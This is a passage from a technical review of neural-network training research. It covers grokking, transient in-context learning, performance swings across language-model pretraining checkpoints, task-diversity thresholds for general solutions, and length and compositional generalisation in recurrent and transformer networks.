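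The reason seems to be that memorising speeds up with size much more than generalising does. The time to memorise, in passes through the training set, was close to

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12\,e^{11.1 f}$$

where *f* is the fraction of the network's capacity that the answers would fill. When *f* is 0.4, this gives about 1,000 passes. A network twice as large has an *f* of 0.2 and needs about 110. Delayed generalisation became consistent near the size at which memorising overtook generalising, although the two points did not match exactly. The fitted formulas also predicted that, for primes above about 168, no size of network would show a delay in every run. At 197 and 199, none of the tested sizes did.

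Kaarel and Dmitry discuss similar evidence from informal experiments in *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*. In most of the networks that Dmitry and Nina Rimsky trained on modular addition, held-out performance jumped long before training accuracy passed 50%. Dmitry suggests that networks often memorise quickly because each stored answer needs very few weights, which training can find easily, whereas they learn a rule slowly until enough of it is in place. On this view, the long delay between memorising and generalising in the famous examples comes from particular set-ups, and networks learn a rule in much the same way whether they do so before or after memorising.

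### A general ability that fades

A network can also lose its general procedure after finding it, contrary to what the two-stage story implies. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports such a case. The transformer saw eight labelled pictures of handwritten characters and then had to label a ninth. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. Every character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead store the labels in its weights and ignore the context.

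To test whether the model was copying, the researchers gave it sequences whose labels were randomly assigned as 0 or 1 each time, so that copying would work but stored labels would not help. Accuracy rose well above the 50% expected from guessing, but the model lost this ability with further training, even though the training loss kept falling. Earlier work with the same set-up had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the ability peaked, while Singh and Chan's longest runs lasted 50 million steps.

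Singh, Chan and colleagues describe this as the opposite of grokking, since the network moves from a more general solution to a less general one. Using deeper networks did not prevent the change, but penalising large weights did, at least for as long as the experiments ran. This suggests that copying needs smaller weights than storing thousands of labels, which fits the argument about weight size from the grokking experiments. The researchers conjecture that, without the penalty, the network may come to rely on stored labels because it matches pictures slightly imprecisely, so recall can lower the loss a little further.

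In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that a hybrid strategy replaced copying in a two-layer transformer. The network had memorised which label belonged to the character, but could use it only if that label appeared in the context. Both strategies relied on nearly the same second layer, and the switch came from a change in the first. Copying emerged quickly only when the hybrid was developing slowly alongside it, so the two strategies helped each other before the hybrid displaced copying. When the researchers used the same picture of a character in the context and in the question, copying persisted. Both studies used small networks and artificial sequences, so they do not establish that in-context learning fades in large language models.

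### Repetition, noise and regularisation

Much of the disagreement between these results comes from differences in the training data. In a modular addition table, one rule gives every answer, so a network that has learned the rule has nothing left to memorise. When some of the labels are random, no rule can predict them, so the network has to keep memorising examples after it has learned the shared patterns. Most real data falls between these two cases.

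Memorising an answer lowers the training error only if the same case, or a close copy, comes up again. The grokking networks went through their training cases thousands of times. Language models usually process most of their pretraining text about once, so memorising a particular passage does much less to lower their training error.

Regularisation, such as weight decay or dropout, seems to affect the later part of training most. In modular addition and in Singh and Chan's experiments, a penalty on large weights favours the solution that needs smaller weights, which in both cases happens to be the more general one.

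### Sudden reversals in language-model pretraining

Pretraining differs from the grokking experiments in all of these respects, so it is a good test of the two-stage story. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-Training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints (copies saved during training) of four models: OLMo3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Apertus with 8 and 70 billion. Both families' training data and checkpoints are public. The models trained on 9 to 90 times as much text as the standard Chinchilla guideline recommends for their size, so too little training can't explain the results.

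Most of the tests are short prompts in which a tempting pattern suggests the wrong answer. In one test, the prompt lists solved sums whose answers happen to count upwards (8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2, 192 − 189 = 3) and ends with the unsolved sum 68 − 60. A model that continues the count answers 4 instead of the correct 8. The real prompts contained 32 solved sums, so continuing the count gave 33. The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the two answers, so that it would not be penalised for an odd answer format.

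OLMo3-32B scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The fall and recovery took about 40 billion tokens, under 2% of the training up to that point. Each score averages four random selections of examples, so a single unlucky prompt didn't cause the drop.

Similar swings appeared on other tests. When the prompt swapped the labels on positive and negative film reviews, models sometimes followed the new labels and sometimes went back to the usual ones. In another test, models had to identify a historical figure from about 90 harmless facts in the prompt. OLMo3-32B recognised Hitler about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onwards, but its accuracy on follow-up questions, such as the name of his doctor, swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. That test had only five questions per person, so the exact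 figures deserve less weight. The effects of fine-tuning also varied between checkpoints, including whether training on insecure code led to broader misbehaviour.

Wen and colleagues considered several ordinary explanations:

- **General noise in test scores.** Scores on ten common datasets, including maths word problems, stayed stable across the same checkpoints.
- **An all-or-nothing score.** A small change in probability can flip an answer from right to wrong. But the swings also appeared when the researchers measured the difference in probability between the right and wrong answers.
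- **Jumps caused by single training steps.** One further step barely changed the model's answers, even with an unusually large learning rate.
- **Fluctuation around a stable average.** Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

There is good evidence against general noise as the explanation, though benchmark scores are not always stable. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters and found persistent short-term fluctuations in eight of nine task categories. Larger models were not reliably steadier, but averaging neighbouring checkpoints reduced the fluctuations. In the last fifth of the 13-billion-parameter model's training, however, the standard deviation on multiple-choice questions was only about 3 percentage points, far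 less than a swing from 81% to 0%. The single-step test is weaker evidence, because it can't rule out a slower drift over the many steps between two checkpoints.

The steady scores on maths problems suggest that OLMo3-32B had not forgotten how to subtract when it scored 0%. More likely, it was continuing a count instead, which is also a general procedure because it works for numbers and prompts the model has never seen. The swings on this test are therefore between two learned procedures, only one of which suits the question, so they are poor evidence that the model returned to memorised solutions. The test with reversed review labels comes closer to comparing the influence of memory with that of in-context learning.

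Larger models did better, but they showed the same swings on harder tasks. On one letter-counting test, OLMo3-7B stayed near 0% throughout, while OLMo3-32B often succeeded. The gain may partly reflect the extra computation that large models receive, because they had no advantage when Wen and colleagues compared models at equal total computation. At a given checkpoint, success on one dataset was usually a poor guide to success on another, though somewhat less so in the larger models.

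Wen and colleagues hypothesise that general circuits compete for limited capacity with shallow ones the model learned early on, and that the data in each stretch of training determines which win. To test the role of the data, they continued training one OLMo3-32B checkpoint on different selections of its pretraining text. Randomly chosen text produced large swings on the counting test, while text from stretches that had originally favoured one procedure, subtraction or counting, kept the model using that procedure. This is fairly direct evidence that the data matters, although it covers only one test and one starting checkpoint. They did not measure how much capacity either procedure used, so the competition for capacity remains a conjecture.

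The researchers also checked whether checkpoints that generalised well had simpler internal activity. Some did and some didn't, and the best complexity measure predicted success only slightly better than a random baseline. None of the measures used the size of the weights, so the result does not directly contradict the weight-size explanation of grokking.

The swings can affect how well a model does after further training. Wen and colleagues gave the same further training in mathematics to two checkpoints, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that had done well across their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that had done badly. The earlier checkpoint then scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, against 29.8% for the later one. It also did better than the final pretraining checkpoint.

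### What remains of the two-stage story

Other studies do find delayed generalisation in pretraining, but they differ in what they count as memorisation. In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024), three models learned to copy text from their prompt after about 38,000 updates, well after the training loss had levelled off. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* examined ten checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model and counted a passage as memorised once the model's loss on it had become low and stable. Scores on related benchmark questions rose later, and the delay was longer for maths and code than for common-sense questions. But a low or steady loss need not mean that the model has stored anything. As *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* acknowledges, a model can use patterns from other text to accurately predict a passage it has not yet seen.

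Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, tried to separate storage from generalisation more directly. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters and tested them on pairs of sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". They checked whether the key phrase from either sentence, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", appeared word for word in the training text. On five kinds of grammar, the main 60-million-parameter model reached 80% accuracy on pairs with such phrases 100 to 900 steps before it did on the others. There was no delay on a sixth kind. Random splits of the same sizes did not reproduce the delay. These splits don't control for word frequency, though, and phrases that appear in the training text probably contain more common words, which may be easier for other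 reasons.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared larger models' predictions with how often word sequences occur in the training text. Agreement with these counts rose to a peak and then levelled off or fell slightly, while accuracy on factual quiz questions improved mostly later. Li and colleagues call the early stage memorisation. But about 72% of the matching sequences were at most four tokens long, and such short sequences recur in many passages. The result is arguably closer to Arpit and colleagues' finding that networks learn simple shared patterns first.

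The two-stage account therefore holds mainly for small tasks where one exact rule covers every case, the network is large enough to store the answers quickly, and training repeats the same examples many times. In language-model pretraining, the evidence supports the looser claim that models tend to learn familiar phrases and short-range patterns before abilities that depend on wider context. Even when a general procedure develops after memorisation, later training can weaken it or make the network rely on a different procedure, without any visible change in the training loss.

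## How much variety in training makes the general solution win

More training can mean more steps on the same material, such as longer practice in the maze agent's five mazes from the same starting squares. It can also mean more examples of each task, such as new starting squares in those mazes, or more distinct tasks, such as new mazes. Extra steps and examples can help a network store its existing tasks more precisely, but every new task gives it more to store. Researchers therefore usually measure task diversity by counting distinct tasks, although what the tasks are like also matters.

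### When storing stops paying

A simple argument about storage suggests why the number of tasks should matter. Suppose that the solution to one task takes *b* bits to store, and that a general procedure takes *C* bits however many tasks it covers. For *M* tasks:

$$\text{cost of storing} = bM, \qquad \text{cost of the procedure} = C, \qquad M^* = \frac{C}{b}$$

Above *M\** tasks, the general procedure takes fewer bits than the memorised solutions. In the maze example, a list of 20 moves takes 40 bits. If route-finding took 60,000 bits (an invented figure), the lists would take 200 bits for five mazes and 400,000 bits for 10,000 mazes, and would match the procedure at 1,500 mazes. The critical dataset size in grokking comes from the same reasoning, applied to single cases instead of tasks.

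The argument assumes that every task takes the same number of bits to store and that stored tasks share nothing. If many mazes had corridors in common, the network could store those once. The argument also assumes that training favours the solution that takes fewer bits, which may not happen in a network with room for every list unless there is some pressure such as weight decay. Training also has to be able to find the procedure, and a procedure that takes few bits can still be hard to reach by small adjustments to the weights.

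A further assumption is that both solutions do equally well on the training tasks. Often they don't, because a learner that knows exactly which tasks can come up has an advantage over one prepared for anything. The minimum description length principle, which *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses to define memorisation, takes account of this. It adds the length of a hypothesis *H* to the length of whatever *H* leaves unexplained in the data *D*:

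$$L(D,H) = L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

Suppose the general procedure leaves ε more bits of error per example than the stored solutions do, and training includes *n* examples of each task. The procedure then has the shorter total description only if *C* + ε*nM* is less than *bM*, which means

$$M > \frac{C}{b - \varepsilon n}$$

If the route-finder's occasional wrong turns add 0.01 bits per practice run, 1,000 runs per maze add 10 bits per maze and raise the break-even point from 1,500 mazes to 60,000 / (40 − 10) = 2,000. At 4,000 runs per maze, the wrong turns add 40 bits, as many as a stored list takes, so storing the lists takes fewer bits in total however many mazes there are. By this calculation, more tasks favour the general solution, while more examples of each task favour storage.

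### Thousands of tasks from one set of digits

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022), Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues generated as many tasks as they liked from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each task used a random projection, which replaces every pixel with a random mixture of all the pixels, and a random relabelling of the ten digits, so that every 3 might be labelled 7. The network was given a sequence of labelled images from one task and had to label the next image. Its weights stayed fixed during tests, so any improvement within a sequence came from in-context learning.

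When an ordinary network saw a single image with no other examples, the number of tasks it could fit grew in proportion to its size, as would happen if each task took up a fixed amount of storage. But a transformer that saw whole sequences could handle a seemingly unlimited number of tasks, including new ones, once both the model and the number of training tasks were large enough. This took at least 2¹³ = 8,192 training tasks.

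Kirsch and colleagues describe three phases as the number of training tasks grows. With few tasks, the transformer memorised them. It labelled images from a familiar task correctly from the start, and seeing more examples made no difference. With more tasks, it moved to task identification, using the examples to work out which of its stored tasks it had been given. Its accuracy rose as it saw more examples in a sequence, but only on tasks from training. In the last phase, general learning, accuracy also rose within a sequence on new tasks, even ones made from different images.

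The change to general learning was abrupt. Kirsch and colleagues trained a small transformer from 32 random starting points for each number of tasks, and nearly every run ended in one of two clusters, memorising solutions or general ones. Some runs began to reach the general cluster at about 6,000 tasks, and all of them did at larger numbers. Near the transition, random differences in the starting weights or training order could therefore decide which kind of solution a network learned.

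To test how far the learned procedure generalised, they trained a transformer on 2²⁵ (about 34 million) tasks, all made from MNIST. They then gave it 99 labelled examples from various image sets and asked it to label the hundredth. For comparison, they trained a simple classifier from scratch by gradient descent on the same examples. Guessing would score about 10%.

| Test images | Transformer | Gradient descent |
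|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 73.7% | 70.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 62.2% | 50.8% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 53.4% | 37.9% |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 19.4% | 14.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 14.6% | 10.2% |
| Random images with random labels | 100% | 100% |

The procedure carried over well to images of clothing and Japanese characters. In a related test, a transformer trained on digits did as well on clothing as one trained on clothing. The good result on random images is weaker evidence that the procedure carries over, because that set had only ten images, which recur within a sequence, so the network could look up an earlier copy. On photographs and house numbers the transformer did little better than guessing, partly because 99 examples are very few for such images. When the researchers first passed all images through a network trained on ImageNet, accuracy on CIFAR10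 rose to about 45%, although the transformer had still learned its procedure from digits alone.

Having enough tasks did not guarantee that the network would learn the general procedure. In a run with 65,536 tasks made from clothing images, the loss barely moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. More tasks made this plateau longer, and larger batches (more tasks per training step) made it shorter. Within a limit of 50,000 steps, a transformer generalised only if it had enough tasks but not too many for its batch size. Using one fixed relabelling for part of every batch removed the plateau. Although this made the training less varied, the network still generalised after first memorising the easy part.

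### Two predictors for the same examples

Researchers can calculate what a perfect memoriser or a perfect general learner would answer in linear regression, but not with images. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) therefore used linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights, *w*. The transformer saw up to 16 examples, each made up of eight input numbers *x* and a target *y* = *w*·*x* plus noise, and predicted every target from the examples before it. In training, *w* always came from a fixed set of *M* lists, but the inputs and noise were new in every sequence, so the transformer could memorise the tasks but never saw the same sequence twice.

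If *w* must be one of the *M* stored lists, the best prediction uses an average of those lists, weighted by how well each fits the examples so far:

$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i\cdot x_j)^2\Big)$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise and the *p*ᵢ add up to 1. This is task identification written as a formula. If *w* can be any list of normally distributed weights, the best prediction comes from ridge regression, which fits a new list to the examples and pulls it slightly towards zero:

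$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Here *X* holds the inputs seen so far, *y* their targets, and *I* is the identity matrix.

In an example with a single weight, the stored values are 1 and 4, σ² = 0.25, and a new task has a true weight of 2. The examples are *x* = 1, *y* = 2 and *x* = 2, *y* = 4. A weight of 1 misses these targets by 1 and 2, while a weight of 4 misses them by 2 and 4, so the first predictor assigns almost all the probability to 1. For *x* = 3 it predicts 3, but the correct answer is 6. Ridge regression estimates the weight as 10 / 5.25 = 1.9 and predicts 5.7. With more examples, ridge regression's prediction would get closer to 6, but the first predictor's would stay at 3.

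With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved almost exactly like the stored-list predictor. With 1,024, it did better than that predictor on new tasks but worse than ridge regression, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues located a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768) by training on more sequences per task. Below the threshold, additional sequences made the transformer more like the stored-list predictor, while above it they made the transformer more like ridge regression, even though this left its loss on the training tasks higher than it could have been. They also built a version of the stored-list predictor with the best possible amount of blur around each list. The transformer still beat it on new tasks, so it was not simply remembering its training tasks imprecisely.

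The threshold depended on the set-up. For a smaller transformer, it lay between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Adding capacity raised the threshold in small models, as the storage argument would suggest, but widening the main model did not change it. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but made predictions less accurate. With 8, 16 and 32 weights per task, the threshold was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶. It therefore grew only in proportion to the number of weights per task, while the space of possible tasks grows exponentially.

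### Trading fit against complexity

One of these results conflicts with the description-length calculation. If more examples per task favour storage, they should not have pushed the transformer towards ridge regression above the threshold. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, argue that they do so only for a time. Their model compares a memorising and a generalising predictor after *N* training steps:

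$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K$$

Here Δ*L* is the advantage of memorising in training loss, and Δ*K* is its disadvantage in complexity, which they estimate by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. The transformer behaves mostly like the memorising predictor when η is positive and mostly like the generalising one when it is negative. Early in training *N* is small and complexity dominates, so the simpler, general predictor wins. Later the difference in fit takes over. The switch comes at

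$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta K}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity gap would make the general solution last four times as long. Adding tasks widens that gap, so the time before memorising takes over grows faster than the number of tasks.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted three constants (α, γ and one that rescales complexity) for each kind of problem, and could then predict the transformers' outputs in training runs they had not used for fitting. In regression, the model explained 97% of the variance on average. Wider networks behaved as if the penalty on complexity were weaker, and memorised more. Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the claim by Raventós and colleagues that training above the threshold moves a transformer only towards the general solution. In their experiments, even transformers trained on very many tasks drifted slowly towards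 memorising. The main evidence comes from a different problem, in which the network is given balls from one of many urns and predicts the next ball. Raventós and colleagues had trained their small transformer four times as long and found no change in the threshold, but they could have missed a slow enough drift. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) studied regression itself and also found evidence of a changing trade-off between loss and complexity, using a different measure of complexity.

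The urn problem is simple enough to solve from first principles. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) describes it in terms of documents, where each document's words are all drawn at random from one of *M* topics. The general solution is to count words and add one to every count. With a vocabulary of four words, if three of the first six words are "cat", this gives a (3 + 1) / (6 + 4) = 40% chance that the next word is "cat". The specialised solution is to work out which known topic the document belongs to and use that topic's exact word frequencies.

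The amount of text needed to learn the counting rule doesn't depend on the number of topics. The specialised solution becomes available only when the training words outnumber the frequencies that define the topics. There are as many of these frequencies as the number of topics times the vocabulary size, so with 8,192 topics and a 64-word vocabulary, the threshold is about 524,000 training words. One-layer transformers matched both predictions without any fitted constants. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that a network will stop using the general rule as its training data grows, unless a limit on its parameters or its training prevents this.

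They also object to calling the specialised solution memorisation, because it stores topics rather than documents and works on new documents from those topics. As with task identification, whether the term fits depends on whether the experimenter holds out single documents or whole topics.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) report in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* that a limit on capacity can make the general solution permanent. Their tasks were Markov chains, random sequences in which each of ten symbols has its own probabilities for what follows it. A network can either identify the chain and recall its stored probabilities, or count what has followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) had already mapped these strategies and found that model size shifts the boundaries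 between them.

Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds. Below about 94 chains, the network went straight to memorising. Between 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, it learned to count first and memorised later, and above that it apparently never switched to memorising. Limited capacity can't explain the first threshold, since the network could store many more than 94 chains. The threshold seems to depend on which mechanism develops faster. It roughly doubled when the researchers slowed the learning of the counting mechanism, and rose about tenfold when they sped up memorising by including each chain's identity in the network's input. With 94 chains, 64 runs from different starting points split into those that soon learned to count and those that never did, much like the two clusters Kirsch and colleagues had found.

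The figure of 7,000 is less certain. Gibson and colleagues extrapolated it from how the delay before memorising grows as chains are added, and a separate estimate gave about 5,000. In a simplified network, the main limit was the layer that turns a chain's identity back into its probabilities. They also confirmed that memorising networks identify tasks, by condensing each sequence into a set of numbers that marks which chain it comes from. When they replaced those numbers with the ones from another chain's sequence, the network predicted according to the other chain.

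These results can largely be reconciled. A network with spare capacity that keeps training on a fixed set of tasks should eventually specialise, but one that has no spare capacity, or that stops training early enough, can keep the general solution. However, not all simplified models show this late switch to specialisation. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), loss on new tasks rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

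### The number of tasks and their range

Raventós and colleagues drew their training tasks from the whole space of possible tasks, so adding tasks also filled that space more densely. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*. They used regression with ten weights and treated each task as a point on a sphere. They drew training tasks only from a cap around one pole and varied both the angle from the pole to the cap's edge and the number of tasks inside the cap.

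With too few training tasks, the transformers failed on new tasks everywhere on the sphere. With many training tasks from a narrow cap of the sphere, they succeeded on new tasks inside the cap but failed on those outside it, even with 2,048 training tasks, the most the researchers tried. Once the cap extended about 120° from its pole and held enough training tasks, they did about equally well over the whole sphere, including the opposite pole.

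This is extrapolation, but over a small region in ten dimensions, where a 120° cap already covers about 94% of the sphere's surface. In three dimensions the cap covers only 75%, yet the threshold was still around 120°, so the share of the space covered can't be the whole explanation. With noisier targets, the cap had to reach about 135°. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) offers a theoretical account of a similar effect, in which varied tasks let a model generalise to regions the training distribution doesn't cover.

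Adding training tasks that poorly match the test tasks can increase a model's error. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derived the error of a simplified transformer whose training tasks vary a lot in some directions and little in others. More training tasks always lowered the error when the test tasks resembled them, but could raise it when the match was poor, presumably because the model learned more precisely which directions it could ignore. Their measure of the match also predicted how well full transformers did on regression.

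### From toy thresholds to large models

These experiments show that a network can learn a general procedure from a finite set of tasks, even when memorising the tasks would give a lower training loss. They also show that more data of the same kind can make a network worse at new tasks if there are too few tasks in training. This is a reason to doubt that the size of a text collection alone produces general ability.

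The thresholds do not carry over from one setting to another. They range from 94 Markov chains to tens of thousands of regression tasks, and change with the size of the network, the regularisation and the difficulty of the tasks. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks, so nobody can say whether a given language model is above or below a threshold.

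Even a network trained with variety well above its threshold has learned a procedure for only one family of tasks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, trained a GPT-2 model on some kinds of mathematical function and tested it on others. It tended to answer with whichever function from its training families best fitted the examples in its prompt. If such a model had seen only straight lines in training, it would fit a straight line to a curve, however many lines it had seen.

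Most of these toy experiments also drew every task equally often, whereas in the ordinary text used to train large models, a few tasks are extremely common and many are rare. In the description-length calculation, storing a particular task shortens the total description once that task has more than *b*/ε examples, which is 4,000 practice runs in the maze example. If something similar holds for language models, a single model could store its most common tasks and use a general procedure for the rest, and no one threshold would describe it.

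## Kinds of unseen situation, and which a learned procedure can handle

An unseen case can differ from the training cases in several ways, and a general procedure may handle some of them but not others. The maze agent, after training on 8-by-8 mazes from one generator, could meet any of the following:

| Kind of unseen situation | What is new | Example for the maze agent |
|---|---|---|
| New draw from the same distribution | Only the particular case | A sixth maze from the same generator |
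| New combination of known parts | Parts that never occurred together in training | A hedge maze with a green exit, after training on hedge mazes with red exits and brick mazes with green ones |
| Longer or larger case | A size beyond the training range | A 50-by-50 maze |
| Changed rules | What actions lead to, or what counts as success | "Up" now moves the agent down |
| New domain | What the observations and actions are about | Planning a delivery round from a written list of roads |

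An ordinary held-out test covers only new draws. The other four kinds are out of distribution whenever the training process would hardly ever produce them. They are ordered very roughly by how far they are from the training situations, but the order isn't a reliable guide to difficulty. For example, an agent may cope with a maze twice as wide but fail on an unfamiliar pairing of wall and exit.

### Unlimited length from short examples

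Some networks work on inputs thousands of times longer than any they trained on. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, studied how this happens in the streaming parity task. The network reads a string of zeros and ones, one symbol at a time, and has to output 0 if the number of ones so far is even and 1 if it is odd. For the string 1011:

| Symbol read | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
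|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct output | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

They used a recurrent network, which keeps an internal state (a list of numbers, here 100 of them) and updates it with every symbol. If *x* is the symbol, *h* the state and *y* the output at step *t*, then

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = g(h_t)$$

The functions *f* and *g* are the same at every step. The network trained on all 2,046 strings of up to ten symbols, and its error also fell to zero on much longer strings, in tests up to length 10,000.

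To find out why, van Rossem and Saxe mapped the network's internal states after each pass through the data. At first the states formed a branching tree, in which each training string led to its own state. This memorised solution fits all the training strings but does not specify how to handle an eleventh symbol.

Then states began to merge. The strings 1011 and 0100 both contain an odd number of ones, so if the same symbols are added to each, the correct outputs still match. Adding a 1, for example, makes the correct output 0 for both. The network can therefore use the same state for both strings without losing accuracy. The same is true of 1011 and 10110. When those two states merge, reading a 0 after 1011 returns the network to the state it was already in, so a branch of the tree becomes a loop. Once enough branches have looped back, every further symbol leads to an existing state, which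 determines the network's behaviour for strings of any length.

Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by continuity, meaning that nearby states produce similar outputs. If two nearby states need the same outputs and one of them already gives the right ones, moving the other state towards it reduces the error. In their simplified model, two states merge if they need the same output after every continuation in the training data and if

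$$C < N\,G^{\,n-m}$$

Here *N* is the number of continuations, *n* is the length of the shortest one, *m* is the length of the shorter of the two strings, and *C* depends on the network. *G* is the factor by which one step initially multiplies the distance between states, and it is below 1 when the starting weights are small. Merging therefore requires enough data, small starting weights and strings that are not too short.

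The experiments fit this well. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged agreed on every future output. Accuracy on strings of length 100 jumped from chance (50%) to 100% once there was enough data and the starting weights were small enough. Some matching states never merged, so the trained network had many more than two states. A standard method for combining states with identical future outputs reduced them to exactly two, one for even and one for odd. The model includes no weight decay, so this route from memorised answers to a rule differs from the one Varma and colleagues proposed for grokking. Networks trained on other, randomly generated finite-state tasks behaved similarly.

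The parity network can handle inputs of any length, but it can't handle a third symbol. Other procedures are just as exact but don't extend without limit in any direction. The network that grokked addition modulo 113 has that number built into the spacing of its clock faces rather than supplied as an input. If the modulus changed to 59, the correct answer to 40 + 50 would be 31, but the network would still answer 90.

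### New combinations of known facts

Ordinary transformers can fail completely at combining two facts they know. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Wang, Yue and colleagues trained small transformers on made-up facts and on conclusions that follow from pairs of them. For instance, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" together imply that Barack's wife was born in 1964. The model had to give the final answer without writing down the intermediate step.

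The training data included 20 facts about each of 2,000 entities. The model saw all 40,000 facts during training, but the researchers used only 95% of them to make the training conclusions. They then tested the model on new pairings of facts that had already appeared in other conclusions and, separately, on pairings of the remaining 5%, which the model had seen only on their own.

The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it got at most 9.2% of the new pairings of practised facts right. After about 50 times as much training it got nearly all of them right, which is another case of grokking. It scored zero on the unpractised facts, even after 2 million steps. Using larger models or more entities did not help.

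The researchers traced the failure to where the model stores its facts. A transformer passes its input through a fixed series of layers, and this model had eight, each with its own weights. The lower layers looked up the first fact (Barack's wife is Michelle) and the upper layers looked up the second (Michelle's year of birth). The upper layers therefore need their own copy of the second fact, which they acquire only if that fact was the second step in some training conclusion. When a fact had not been practised this way, the model found the intermediate entity but could not look up the second fact, because its upper layers had no copy.

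The same kind of model did much better at comparison, where it learned facts such as people's ages and had to work out which of two people was older. It succeeded even with facts it had never used in a comparison, though again only after long training. In this task the model can look up both ages at the same time, in the same lower layers, so one copy of each fact is enough.

The experiments also refine the idea of a critical dataset size. Suppose that training contains *A* facts and φ conclusions per fact. Then, roughly,

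$$\text{facts to store by memorising} = A(1+\varphi), \qquad \text{facts to store with the rule} \le 2A$$

When φ is 7.2, memorising takes at least four times as much storage as the rule. Doubling the number of entities doubles both storage requirements, and indeed it did not change how far generalisation lagged behind memorisation. Raising φ reduced this lag, and at φ = 18 the model reached 96.7% on new pairings of practised facts before it had finished fitting its training data.

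If the model fails because its upper layers lack a copy of the facts, using the same weights in all layers should fix the problem. Wang and colleagues found that sharing weights between the lower and upper halves did allow the model to combine unpractised facts, though it learned slowly. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea to a model that runs the same block of four layers several times. The model failed on unpractised facts with one pass through the block, but learned to combine them in about 7,000 epochs with two passes and about 2,000 with four. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as two passes, never learned to combine them.

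Looping also let the models follow longer chains of facts than they had trained on. A model trained with eight passes on chains of up to 12 facts could follow chains of 19 if it was allowed extra passes in the test. A model trained with six passes got to 14. Beyond a certain point, though, more passes made the answers worse, so there was still a limit on the length of chain these models could follow, whereas there was no such limit for parity.

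Two other studies suggest that looping has limits. *DiscoLoop* (2026) found that plain looped transformers do not fully solve the two-fact task, because the first pass produces the intermediate entity in a different form from the one the next pass requires. Converting it to the required form removed nearly all of the shortfall. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that even a grokked model with shared weights may not apply its circuit to new facts as well as expected.

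All of these models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. A model that can write "Michelle" before continuing receives the name as input and can look up the second fact in its lower layers. The failure is therefore weak evidence of what language models can do when they reason in writing.

### Longer inputs in transformers

Unlike recurrent networks, transformers trained to compute parity on short strings typically fail on longer ones. A transformer processes all the symbols in parallel through a fixed number of layers, with no single step that repeats for each symbol. On some other tasks transformers extend to longer inputs easily, and by 2026 there was a good theory of which tasks these are.

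*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) bases its account of length generalisation on C-RASP, a very small programming language. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that have some property, add, subtract and compare such counts, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". It can make only limited use of a symbol's position. To decide whether a string has more *a*'s than *b*'s, a program counts both and compares the counts, which works for strings of any length. No C-RASP program can compute parity, because comparing counts doesn't show whether a count is even.

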